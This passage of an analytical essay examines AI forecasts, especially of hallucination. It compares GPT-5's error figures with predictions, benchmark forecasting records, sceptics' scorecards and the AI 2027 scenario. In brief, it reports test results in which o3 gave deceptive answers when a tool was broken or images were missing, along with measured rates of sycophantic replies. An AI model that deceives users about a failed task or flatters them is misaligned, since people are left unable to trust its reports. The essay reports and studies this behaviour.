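| GPT-5, fast model | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The figures in the announcement come from the middle column, which counts only responses with a *major* error and shows exact reductions of 44% and 78%. OpenAI's announcement left out the word "major", and so did Fortune (2025) when it reported the figures that day. The fast model's share of claims with any error, major or minor, was only 26% lower than GPT-4o's. The Algorithmic Bridge's *GPT-5 Is Here*, an enthusiastic review, mixed up the two measures and gave the fall from 20.6% to 11.6% as 26% instead of 44%.

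The fast model's answers also contained 13% fewer correct claims per response than GPT-4o's. They therefore had fewer major errors partly because they contained fewer claims, which may or may not help the user.

The grading is also uncertain. People who independently judged some of the claims agreed with the grading model 75% of the time. OpenAI examined the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Still, the 25% disagreement rate is about twice the highest error rate in the first column, so the absolute rates could be quite far off. Comparisons between models are more reliable, as long as the grader makes similar mistakes about each of them.

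If the comparisons are right, OpenAI may have come close to the fivefold cut that Metaculus forecasters had predicted, less than six weeks after their question closed. In this test, GPT-4o made major errors in 4.3 times as many responses as the GPT-5 reasoning model did, and GPT-4o was already more accurate than the original GPT-4. But OpenAI ran the test itself and allowed web search, and most ChatGPT questions went to the fast model instead of the reasoning model.

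### Large gains on long answers, small ones on obscure facts

The improvement almost disappears on SimpleQA, the test of short and obscure factual questions, when the models can't search.

| SimpleQA without web search | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% |
| GPT-5, fast model | 46% | 47% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 55% | 40% |

The reasoning model knew almost nothing more than o3. Most of its small gain came from abstaining on about 5% of the questions, while o3 answered essentially all of them. (GPT-5-thinking-mini, which abstained on half, was a smaller model in the same family.)

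Search can't fully explain the better results on ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI also tested long answers, using one set of questions about objects and concepts and another calling for biographies of well-known people. The GPT-5 reasoning model made less than a fifth as many errors as o3 on these questions, with or without search. With search, about 1% or less of its claims were wrong, compared with about 5% of o3's, according to another OpenAI chart.

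The most likely explanation is that a model writing a biography can leave out a date it isn't sure of, while on SimpleQA it is asked for that one date. The biographies were also of well-known people, so the model had more facts to choose from. One weakness of this test is that OpenAI used o3 as the grader. If o3 learned something false, it may mark the same error as correct when grading its own answers, although it could search the web. That would make o3 look more accurate than it is, so the true gap could be larger.

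OpenAI also trained the reasoning model to admit when it couldn't do a task, by giving it tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, for example because a tool was broken or a file was missing, and rewarding it for saying so. When OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about images, o3 still answered confidently 87% of the time and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. When web browsing was broken, the share of deceptive responses fell from 61% with o3 to 11% with GPT-5.

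The results were much weaker on AbstentionBench, a broader set of questions that are unanswerable, badly posed or missing information. GPT-5 declined 53% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 44% for o3. So the model learned to admit failure in situations like those it had practised, but this carried over only partly to others.

### The reception

Users soon posted examples of GPT-5 making basic errors, such as miscounting the Bs in "blueberry" or inventing names for US states on a map. These examples don't conflict with OpenAI's figures. If 11.6% of responses contain a major error, about 116,000 in every million do, and people tend to share the funniest ones. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the series, adds that a model may answer a question correctly when it is asked one way and wrongly when it is asked another. A lower average error rate therefore doesn't help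 much if a user's questions are the kind the model gets wrong.

The router also made users' experiences less consistent. In OpenAI's test, the fast model's responses contained a major error more than twice as often as the reasoning model's, so two people who asked "GPT-5" similar questions could form very different opinions of it.

Users also complained about losing GPT-4o, which GPT-5 replaced as the default in ChatGPT, along with o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5. Many missed GPT-4o's warmer manner, and OpenAI gave paying users access to it again within days. OpenAI had deliberately made GPT-5 less flattering. In a test designed to provoke excessive agreement, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. OpenAI acknowledged in its announcement that reducing flattery can also reduce user satisfaction. These complaints are therefore weak evidence about GPT-5's accuracy,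 and some may be a result of making it more honest.

Reviewers disagreed about GPT-5. The Algorithmic Bridge considered the fall in hallucinations the only feature worth writing about and concluded that "somehow, OpenAI has delivered." *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* criticized misleading performance graphs and usage limits. It also noted that GPT-5 scored 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of visual puzzles, while the older Grok 4 scored 16%.

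Some of GPT-5's leads were also very small. Data Phoenix notes that GPT-5 scored 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, compared with 74.5% for Claude 4.1 Opus. This lead is doubtful because OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks. If GPT-5 had failed the other 23, its score would have been 71.5%.

An article from the University of Edinburgh suggested that the router might be an admission that language models can't get much better. The router seems like weak evidence for that, because sending easy questions to a cheaper model saves money however fast the best model is improving. OpenAI also said it planned to merge the two models into one.

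### Where GPT-5 stood against the trend

Two measures allow a fairer comparison with earlier models. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, so that Epoch can compare models tested on different benchmarks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The Epoch figures below are from its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra, and the METR figures are from *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) and a related table.

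| Model | Release | Epoch index | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 (full version) | December 2024 | 142.3 | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | 214 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | |

GPT-5 set a new high on Epoch's index. Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. At that rate, GPT-5 should have scored about 152. It fell perhaps 2 points short, which is too small a difference to mean much.

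On METR's measure, the time horizon grew by a factor of 3.6 in the five and a half months between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5, doubling about every 90 days. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. GPT-5 is probably one of the models METR used to calculate that trend, which would partly explain the close match. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. A full 20% reduction would put GPT-5's time horizon at 171 minutes, still almost 50 times as long as GPT-4's.

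GPT-5 felt like a small step in August 2025 because people had already seen most of the improvement over GPT-4 in earlier models. GPT-5 was 24.2 points above GPT-4 on Epoch's index, but 16.5 of those points (68%) had come with o1 eight months earlier. Similarly, on METR's measure, about 69% of the doublings between GPT-4 and GPT-5 had happened by the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Many of them had already been impressed by o3, which OpenAI previewed in December 2024. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, called it a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities", as Fortune (2024) reported. If OpenAI had called that model GPT-5, it would have seemed a much bigger advance, and the model released in August 2025 would have been a respectable update.

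Model names also made comparisons harder because people judged GPT-5 by the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. With steady progress, the next jump is as large as the last only if the developer waits as long and releases no other models in between.

Neither measure is strong evidence about hallucination, though. A time horizon of 214 minutes means that GPT-5 fails half of the tasks of that length, and Epoch's index rewards right answers on benchmarks that mostly don't penalize wrong ones. A model can therefore be exactly on trend and still make up someone's birthday, so these trends were not grounds for expecting GPT-5 to be reliable.

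### How the sceptics' forecasts did

In October 2023 Bill Gates told the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* that GPT technology had reached a plateau and that GPT-5 would not be much better than GPT-4. The Decoder's *Bill Gates does not expect GPT-5 to be much better than GPT-4* reports that his standard for a major improvement was the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he called "incredible". He acknowledged that many good people at OpenAI, including Altman, disagreed with him, and that he could be wrong.

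After the launch, Gamepressure's *Bill Gates already said 2 years ago that ChatGPT-5 wouldn't be a revolution* presented Gates as having foreseen the disappointment. He did predict the mood well. But he was comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4, and the 61-fold increase in time horizon shows he was wrong to expect it to be "not much better". He had underestimated OpenAI before. In February 2023 he told *Forbes* that he hadn't believed its approach would scale until the company convinced him.

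A more generous reading is that Gates was talking about making the same kind of model bigger. The closest test of that is the scaled-up GPT-4.5, which never had the impact of GPT-4. Reasoning training then provided much of the progress he didn't expect.

Gates was more optimistic about errors. He expected AI software to become more accurate and cheaper within "two to five years", enough to make new and reliable applications possible, according to a translation in BizPac Review (2023). That window runs from October 2025 to October 2028. GPT-5's lower error rates suggest that he was at least right that accuracy would improve.

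In February 2025, Marcus argued that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI, and that OpenAI had implicitly admitted it would not reach GPT-5 through bigger clusters and more data alone. GPT-5 fits the second claim, since its best results depend on reasoning. Marcus also thought that reasoning would help mainly in mathematics and coding, where developers can generate huge amounts of data with checked answers, and that it was unlikely to work well in the open-ended real world.

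OpenAI's results count against the last claim. The reasoning model made far fewer errors than the fast model on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, most of which are presumably not about mathematics or code. But o3 was also a reasoning model, and it did no better than GPT-4o on the same test. So reasoning alone was not enough, and much of the improvement came from whatever else OpenAI changed between o3 and GPT-5. Marcus was right that hallucinations would remain, as he had been in 2023.

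### GPT-6 Astra and the claim of general intelligence

OpenAI itself made the boldest claim about GPT-6 Astra. At the launch on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said that when people look back in a couple of years to decide when AGI was created, "I think it might be about this model," according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Brockman hedged this prediction about what people will think with "I think" and "might", but it is still far stronger than anything Murati or Scott said about the generation that became GPT-5.

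The best evidence for it was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, the successor to the visual puzzles on which GPT-5 had done badly. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer, a model keeps only the notes it writes for itself. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and a feature OpenAI designed condenses long sessions to free up space.

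| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With its memory intact, Astra solved nearly everything, even at low effort. This suggests that with the Standard harness, it had more trouble keeping track of what it had learned than working out the games. The higher score isn't cheating, since people also remember their earlier moves when they play a game. But the lower score is the right one for comparing Astra with other companies' models, and it is still about twice the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored in July.

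The table also explains a disputed score. Live Science repeats a report that a draft of OpenAI's announcement listed 98.6% before the published version gave 99.9%. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, suspected OpenAI of rerunning tests to get the best possible score. Both numbers are in ARC Prize's results, at different effort settings, and OpenAI states in its footnotes that it reports the maximum at any effort. This is selective reporting, but here it added only 1.3 points. The researchers had a better complaint about a hallucination figure that OpenAI halved after the launch and then changed back.

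ARC Prize called Astra a "noticeable step-function change" but wrote, "we are not claiming that it is AGI." By ARC Prize's definition, an AGI could learn every skill that people can, and just as efficiently. ARC-AGI-3 tests only part of that, because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, which most real work lacks. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, which Astra didn't do.

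However, ARC Prize had been too pessimistic on one point. Before launching the test, it guessed that AI systems would need many more moves than people even when they solved a game. With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer moves than the typical successful player on 96% of levels.

Astra looks less exceptional on broader tests. On Artificial Analysis's general ranking, it scored 61.2, compared with 60.9 for its predecessor and 65.7 for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI included all three scores in its announcement, so they contradict only the impression that Astra was far ahead at everything, not OpenAI's own results, as Live Science suggests. It did worse than its predecessor on tests of customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents, and OpenAI charges two and a half times as much per token for it.

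Epoch's index falls between these two accounts. Astra scored 167, which is 17 points more than GPT-5 scored 13 months earlier. That is about 16 points a year, close to the existing trend. METR has no time-horizon figure for Astra, and by May 2026 it already considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

Astra's results came closer to the claims made for it than GPT-5's did to the AGI rumours of 2023, but calling it AGI still asks too much of the evidence. On AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can complete business tasks that involve several applications, Astra succeeded 41.4% of the time. That is more than double its predecessor's 18.1%, but nowhere near the 99% reliability that Suleyman had associated with GPT-6. (OpenAI gives no human score on this test, so we can't tell how much better a person would do.)

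Brockman's prediction can't be graded before about 2028, and the result will depend on which definition of AGI people use. Astra already meets Chen's 2023 standard, under which a heated debate about whether a model is AGI proves that it is.

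## How these misses fit with the record of underpredicted language abilities

Forecasters expected too much of the fixes for hallucination, but many people who study AI forecasts say that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how quickly language models improve. If both observations are right, hallucination must differ in some way from the abilities that surprised people.

### The case that forecasters expect too little

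In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, opened a forecasting contest on the site Hypermind. Professional forecasters competed for cash prizes by predicting the best score any AI system would reach on four tests by the end of June in each of the next four years. Two of the tests, MATH and MMLU, were for language models. MATH contains problems from mathematics contests, and MMLU contains multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level.

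*AI Forecasting One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compared the first forecasts with the results. When the contest opened, the best model got 6.9% of MATH right. The forecasters predicted 12.7% for June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. They had thought scores that high very unlikely on both benchmarks.

The MATH miss looked worse by chance, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts fell due. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a well-regarded forecasting group, about $2,500 for a separate forecast, and it gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score that high by 2026. Steinhardt himself had thought the contest's MATH forecasts were too optimistic. A year later, in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), he included himself among the experts who had underestimated progress.

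*What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives a more recent example. The institute asked experts to predict the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the 2030 figure soon after the survey closed. The test's problems change over time, so later models could score lower on a harder set, but the institute still concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

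### Average scores and rare errors

One explanation is that forecasters underrate how fast average scores rise on a fixed test and overrate how fast the remaining errors disappear. Steinhardt's contest offers some support for this. One of its tests, adversarial CIFAR-10, measures how well a program recognizes small pictures that someone has altered slightly to fool it. It is closer to the problem of hallucination because it shows whether a generally capable program still fails in awkward cases. Progress on it was somewhat slower than the forecasters predicted, even though the same people, using the same method, had underestimated progress in mathematics.

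This is only one test, and the miss was much smaller than the one on MATH. Converting scores into error rates gives more evidence. The rise on MATH from 6.9% to 50.3% surprised forecasters, but the best model's error rate fell only from 93.1% to 49.7%, a factor of 1.9. The hallucination question on Metaculus required a cut by a factor of 5.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports a survey that allows the same calculation. Its 421 participants, many of them early in their AI careers, predicted what the best AI scores on several tests would be at the end of 2025. The last two columns below are calculated from the scores.

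| Test | Starting score | Forecast | Result | Expected cut in errors | Actual cut in errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 2021–22 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 1.1 times | 1.9 times |
| FrontierMath, 2025 | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.6 times | 1.7 times |
| Cybench (cybersecurity), 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 times | 3.6 times |
| OSWorld (computer use), 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.9 times | 2.8 times |
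| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs), 2025 | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 3.8 times | 2.4 times |

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was the only one that was too high, and the only one in which participants expected errors to fall by more than half. This is still true if we start from the 71.7% that OpenAI's o3 scored around the time of the survey. From that score, participants expected errors to fall by a factor of 2.4, but they fell by a factor of 1.5. Some participants had argued that scores usually shoot up towards the maximum once they start to climb.

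That pattern fits the explanation well, but part of the miss on SWE-bench Verified may be due to faulty problems in the test. Epoch doubts this in its article, citing estimates that only 5% to 10% of the problems are faulty. OpenAI later audited the 138 of the 500 problems that models failed most often, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. Those faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole set, so a model might struggle to get much above 84% without cheating, and 88% may have been out of reach however good the models became.

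The table also shows that a fivefold cut in errors was not absurd to expect. A fivefold cut over two years requires errors to fall by a factor of about 2.2 each year, and errors on three of the five tests fell faster than that. Hallucinations declined more slowly, at least until GPT-5. This is likely because these tests, like most benchmarks, give credit only for success, so a model can improve on all five without becoming more likely to abstain. The slower decline may therefore have less to do with hallucinations being rare errors than with popular tests not penalizing them.

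Forecasts also depended on the standard that forecasters had in mind. While the Metaculus crowd still gave an 80% chance to a fivefold cut, Manifold's traders thought a complete fix by the end of 2025 was unlikely. One Manifold user argued that in this kind of problem each extra "nine" of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, takes a technical leap. People who think this way will doubt forecasts that errors will vanish, but may still be too hopeful about a large reduction.

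### People with something to sell

The two records may also differ because different people made the forecasts. Executives made the hallucination forecasts, while academics and professional forecasters made most of the forecasts that proved too low.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the vast majority of its panel's forecasts fall far short of what the leaders of AI companies say about imminent superintelligence. This shows that the executives are more optimistic, but not that they are wrong. The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. OpenAI has already announced a result on Navier–Stokes, the subject of one of those problems, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (October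 2026). If that result amounts to a solution and survives checking, the cautious experts will again have underestimated AI's progress in mathematics.

Executives had as much reason to exaggerate their models' mathematical ability as the models' honesty. Commercial interest explains their optimism about both, but it doesn't explain why mathematical ability improved more than experts expected while honesty improved less than optimists expected.

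The volunteers on Metaculus had nothing to sell and still expected the fivefold cut, which counts against commercial interest as a full explanation. The site's forecasters also don't seem to be optimistic about everything. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, examined 69 questions from a tournament with cash prizes and found that Metaculus forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks. They may not have been the people who answered the hallucination question, but the tournament gives us the closest we have to one group forecasting progress on both hallucination and benchmarks.

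Executives may still have influenced the volunteers, who read the same interviews as everyone else. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, described something similar in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018). He found that he did best where he could extrapolate from numbers, and worse where he had relied on conversations with a few bullish experts. Forecasters in 2023 had long series of benchmark scores to extrapolate from, but nobody had a comparable series for hallucination. That would have left them more dependent on what developers told them.

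### Early or wrong

Some of the optimists could reasonably say that they got the direction right and only the date wrong. The Metaculus forecasters had allowed almost 25 months for a fivefold cut, and by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-5's reasoning model came close after 26.

But without a limit on how late a forecast may come true, any miss can be excused as "early, not wrong." One way to set a limit is to stretch every deadline by the same factor and see which forecasts come true. Levermore (2023) did this with a 2016 survey of AI experts' predictions of when AI would reach various narrow milestones. The forecasts had an average squared error of 0.21, where lower is better. Multiplying the experts' timelines by 1.5 raised the error to 0.26, so those experts were not generally too early.

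We can apply the same factor to the forecasts about hallucination:

- The fivefold cut gets until July 2026 and probably comes true, since models improved further after GPT-5. Nobody has officially tested this, though.
- Habib's fix "within a year" gets until October 2025 and still fails.
- Altman's prediction that people would no longer be talking about hallucinations gets until June 2026. It fails too, since by that month the count of court cases involving invented material had passed 1,500.
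- Suleyman's "largely eliminated by 2025" gets until about March 2027, if we allow him the whole of 2025 to begin with.

Suleyman's prediction is the hardest to judge. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gave about 5% wrong answers on AA-Omniscience in November 2026, so someone could fairly say it had "largely eliminated" hallucinations about a year late. But other leading models still gave wrong answers several times as often.

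Some forecasts about other abilities have come close to true after a delay. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor graded this false in *2025 in AI predictions*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Anthropic is reporting on its own product, and an AI developer is hardly a typical company. But the figure suggests that what Amodei predicted was possible and would take at least twice as long as he said.

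Habib's forecast and Altman's second claim did worst after the deadlines were extended. Both predicted that a problem would end, while the forecast that did best predicted a measurable reduction. We would expect this if forecasters overestimate progress in removing the last errors, so the lateness of the fixes and the persistence of rare errors may be parts of the same explanation.

### Whether there is a pattern at all

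There may also be no real pattern to explain. People remember forecasts that missed badly, and anyone can list misses in either direction. Steinhardt's contest avoids this selection because he chose all four tests before he knew the results, but people retell it selectively. The miss on MATH became famous, while few people mention that progress on adversarial CIFAR-10 was slower than expected.

Larger collections of forecasts show much less bias. When Prieto pooled all 69 questions, he found no evidence that forecasters were too optimistic or too pessimistic. They had underestimated benchmark scores but overestimated things like the number of research papers and the power of the fastest computers. In the survey that Levermore scored, the experts expected 9 milestones to happen by early 2023, and he judged that 10 had.

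These results are less reassuring than they look, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average. Prieto also found that overoptimistic forecasts were usually far too optimistic. He doubts that some of the measures have much to do with AI progress. For example, many of the fastest supercomputers run physics simulations and don't contain the kind of chip that AI models need. The measures that forecasters overestimated don't track rare errors, so they don't support the idea that forecasters are too hopeful about removing them.

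Metaculus reviewed its record on 152 AI questions in 2023 and found that its forecasts clearly beat simple baselines. But its reviewers acknowledged that a good record across all AI questions may not carry over to any particular one, and that nobody knows which questions belong together. The main difficulty here is deciding how to group hallucination. If it belongs with benchmark scores, the fivefold miss is an exception, but if it belongs with adversarial CIFAR-10, we should have expected the miss.

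The two crowd questions about hallucination are some evidence that the crowd was overoptimistic, but far from proof. Even a perfectly calibrated crowd will be wrong on a fifth of its 80% forecasts. An overoptimistic crowd whose 80% forecasts come true only half the time is 2.5 times as likely to miss on any one of them. Someone who began by thinking the two possibilities equally likely should therefore be about 71% confident, after one miss, that the crowd was overoptimistic.

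Comparing the Metaculus question with the Manifold one is also inconclusive. They set different standards, but they also had different participants, rewards and judges, and one had much vaguer rules. Any of these might explain why Manifold's traders were more doubtful. Metaculus opened a companion question on the same day, and forecasters there were too pessimistic about a smaller improvement. Comparing the two Metaculus questions removes some of these differences, but both outcomes depended on a few OpenAI releases, so they are not independent evidence.

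### The sceptics' scorecards

Gary Marcus, who correctly predicted that GPT-5 would still hallucinate, claims one of the best forecasting records. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he writes that "by my count" sixteen of his seventeen high-confidence predictions for 2025 were correct. The piece doesn't identify the one that failed.

Marcus's original list, in *Review of past predictions*, shows how he could do so well. In at least nine of the seventeen predictions, he said that an existing situation would "continue", such as copyright lawsuits, weak regulation in the United States, and hallucinations. Others were almost certain to come true. He predicted that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce in 2025, and Metaculus' *Gary Marcus's AI Forecasts* put the chance of that at 99.9%. He also ruled out artificial general intelligence that year, and Metaculus gave it only a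 4% chance of arriving. These odds come from late in the year, when the answers were clearer than in January. But if each of seventeen predictions has a 95% chance of coming true, we should expect about sixteen to be right.

Safe predictions can still be useful when influential people are saying the opposite, as Elon Musk was about human-level AI. But a score of sixteen out of seventeen doesn't show that Marcus foresaw more than other people. For example, he correctly predicted that hallucinations would "continue to haunt" generative AI. That could have been true even if OpenAI had achieved the fivefold cut, so it didn't distinguish his view from that of the Metaculus forecasters who expected a large improvement.

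Independent graders are less generous than Marcus about his record, though not always. The creator of Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* called Marcus's grading of his 2024 predictions "somewhat debatable". But Taylor confirmed one of Marcus's more specific predictions for 2025, which concerned a list of demanding tasks. Marcus had bet Brundage about how many of the tasks AI would manage by the end of 2027, and he predicted that no single system would solve more than four of them in 2025. Taylor judged that AI could perhaps do one.

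The count also leaves out eight predictions that Marcus made with medium or low confidence. One was that 2025 "could well be" the year when the valuations of major AI companies started to fall, but they rose. Marcus had already admitted that he was "flat out wrong about investors" in 2024, when he doubted that OpenAI would raise another large round. He then predicted that people would remember 2025 as the year of the "peak bubble", though he allowed that valuations might rise further before falling. In September 2026 OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*. Marcus told readers not to expect his predictions for 2026 to do as well as the previous year's.

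Other sceptical forecasts underestimated what models would be able to do. In 2023 Taylor predicted that language models in 2025 would still be unable to solve a puzzle that asks for a sequence of exactly 20 words with particular repetitions, or at least some similar puzzle that people find easy. She graded her forecast false and wrote that she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models. The Apple researchers who doubted that more training data would help models reason made a similar mistake, since models were doing research-level mathematics two years later.

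Taylor's collection as a whole makes the optimists look worse. It has twelve predictions about 2025, ten of them for rapid change. She graded nine of the ten false, mostly false or likely false, and the other partly correct. But she chose the predictions herself, and she warns that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to expect a lot from AI. She also marked as false a forecast of only a 60% chance that a model would solve a Millennium Prize Problem in 2025. Events given a 60% chance should fail to happen four times in ten, so one such miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting.

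### AI 2027

Like executives and enthusiasts on social media, some researchers and forecasters have expected too much. In April 2025, a group of them published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply. The group included many specific numbers so that they could check the scenario later. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that, in aggregate, quantitative measures moved at about 65% of the predicted pace in 2025, which amounts to about eight months of the expected progress over the year.

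Well-informed forecasters do not always expect too little. Eli Lifland took part in forecasting results on the MATH benchmark in 2021, and in a comment on Steinhardt's review he called his own prediction "quite poor" because it was far too low. Four years after that forecast, he helped write a scenario that predicted faster progress than occurred.

The scenario was not Lifland's own best guess, so it doesn't simply show that he had overcorrected. He said on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its overall timeline was close to the median forecast of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when the team started writing. He also said they had traded some plausibility for detail, since a vague story is more likely to be true than a specific one.

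The 65% is an average of very different results. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, one of the graders said that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario. The measure of how much AI speeds up AI research did much worse, partly because its starting point was wrong. The AI Futures Project said it had set its early 2025 estimate too high because METR hadn't yet published an experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Correcting the starting point lowers the estimate for every later date, even if the rate of improvement was about right.

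The scenario's authors, like Marcus, graded their own work. They had less reason to be generous to themselves, because they reported that their scenario had run too fast. But they still had to choose which measures to include and how to weight them, and those choices affect the result. In the survey Epoch analysed, which covered the same year, the forecasts for benchmark scores were mostly close or too low. Participants also predicted combined annualized revenue of $16 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, when the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Someone who looked only at revenue would conclude that forecasters were still far too cautious.

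### The precedent of speech recognition

Technology companies had been promising since the 1990s to fix another persistent kind of error, mistakes in speech recognition. In 1997 Bill Gates predicted that within ten years, speech recognition would work well enough to become a standard part of how people use computers. Ten years later, most people still typed. In 2008 he said Microsoft expected people to search the internet more by voice than by keyboard within five years, but that didn't happen on time either.

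By the late 2010s, speech recognition was good enough that people routinely dictated messages to their phones and gave commands to smart speakers. The optimists were right that the technology would improve, but they underestimated how accurate it had to be before people would rely on it. If a program gets 95% of words right and its errors are independent, it transcribes a 20-word sentence without a mistake only about 36% of the time. At 99% accuracy, this rises to about 82%. For the same reason, a report with 100 factual claims is unreliable even when nearly all of them are true.

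Hallucination may be a harder problem than speech recognition. People dictating a message know what they said and can see at once when a word is wrong, but chatbot users usually don't know the answer to the question they asked. However, a language model can abstain, an option a speech program doesn't have when the words are difficult. The comparison is also open to the objection about memorable cases, since people remember speech recognition because the forecasts kept failing.

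### What a fair sample would need

To find out whether forecasters treat hallucination differently, someone would have to collect forecasts by a rule, without knowing how they turned out. The rule might be to include every AI question that opened on one site in a given year, or everything a company's chief executive said about future models. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, does something similar with its own predictions. It has graded 69 of them from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. This record is more informative than a list of successes because it includes all the failures, but the publishers still choose what to predict and grade the results themselves.

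The same people would also have to forecast both kinds of progress, as Steinhardt's contestants did. Otherwise we can't tell whether the misses differ because some forecasts concerned average scores and others rare errors, or because some came from cautious academics and others from hopeful executives. Each forecast would need a probability, a deadline, and a test that an outsider could run. For hallucination, the test should specify the questions, whether the model can search, and how to count abstentions. It should also measure improvement as a reduction in errors, so that we can compare it with gains on other tests.

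The number of questions matters too. Suppose one crowd's 80% forecasts come true 80% of the time and another's come true 60% of the time. On 25 independent questions, we would expect about 20 forecasts to come true for the first crowd and 15 for the second, with chance typically moving each figure by 2 or 3, so 25 questions are just about enough to tell the crowds apart. We would need 25 questions about rare errors and another 25 about average scores, but so far there are only a handful about hallucination.

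It would be difficult to make the questions independent. Twenty-five questions about the errors of the next flagship model would all depend on one company's training decisions, so they would provide little more evidence than a single question. A better set would cover several developers and several years, and would include rare errors outside language models, such as a self-driving car's mistakes in unusual traffic. The forecasters would also have to record their answers long before the deadline, while the outcome was still uncertain.
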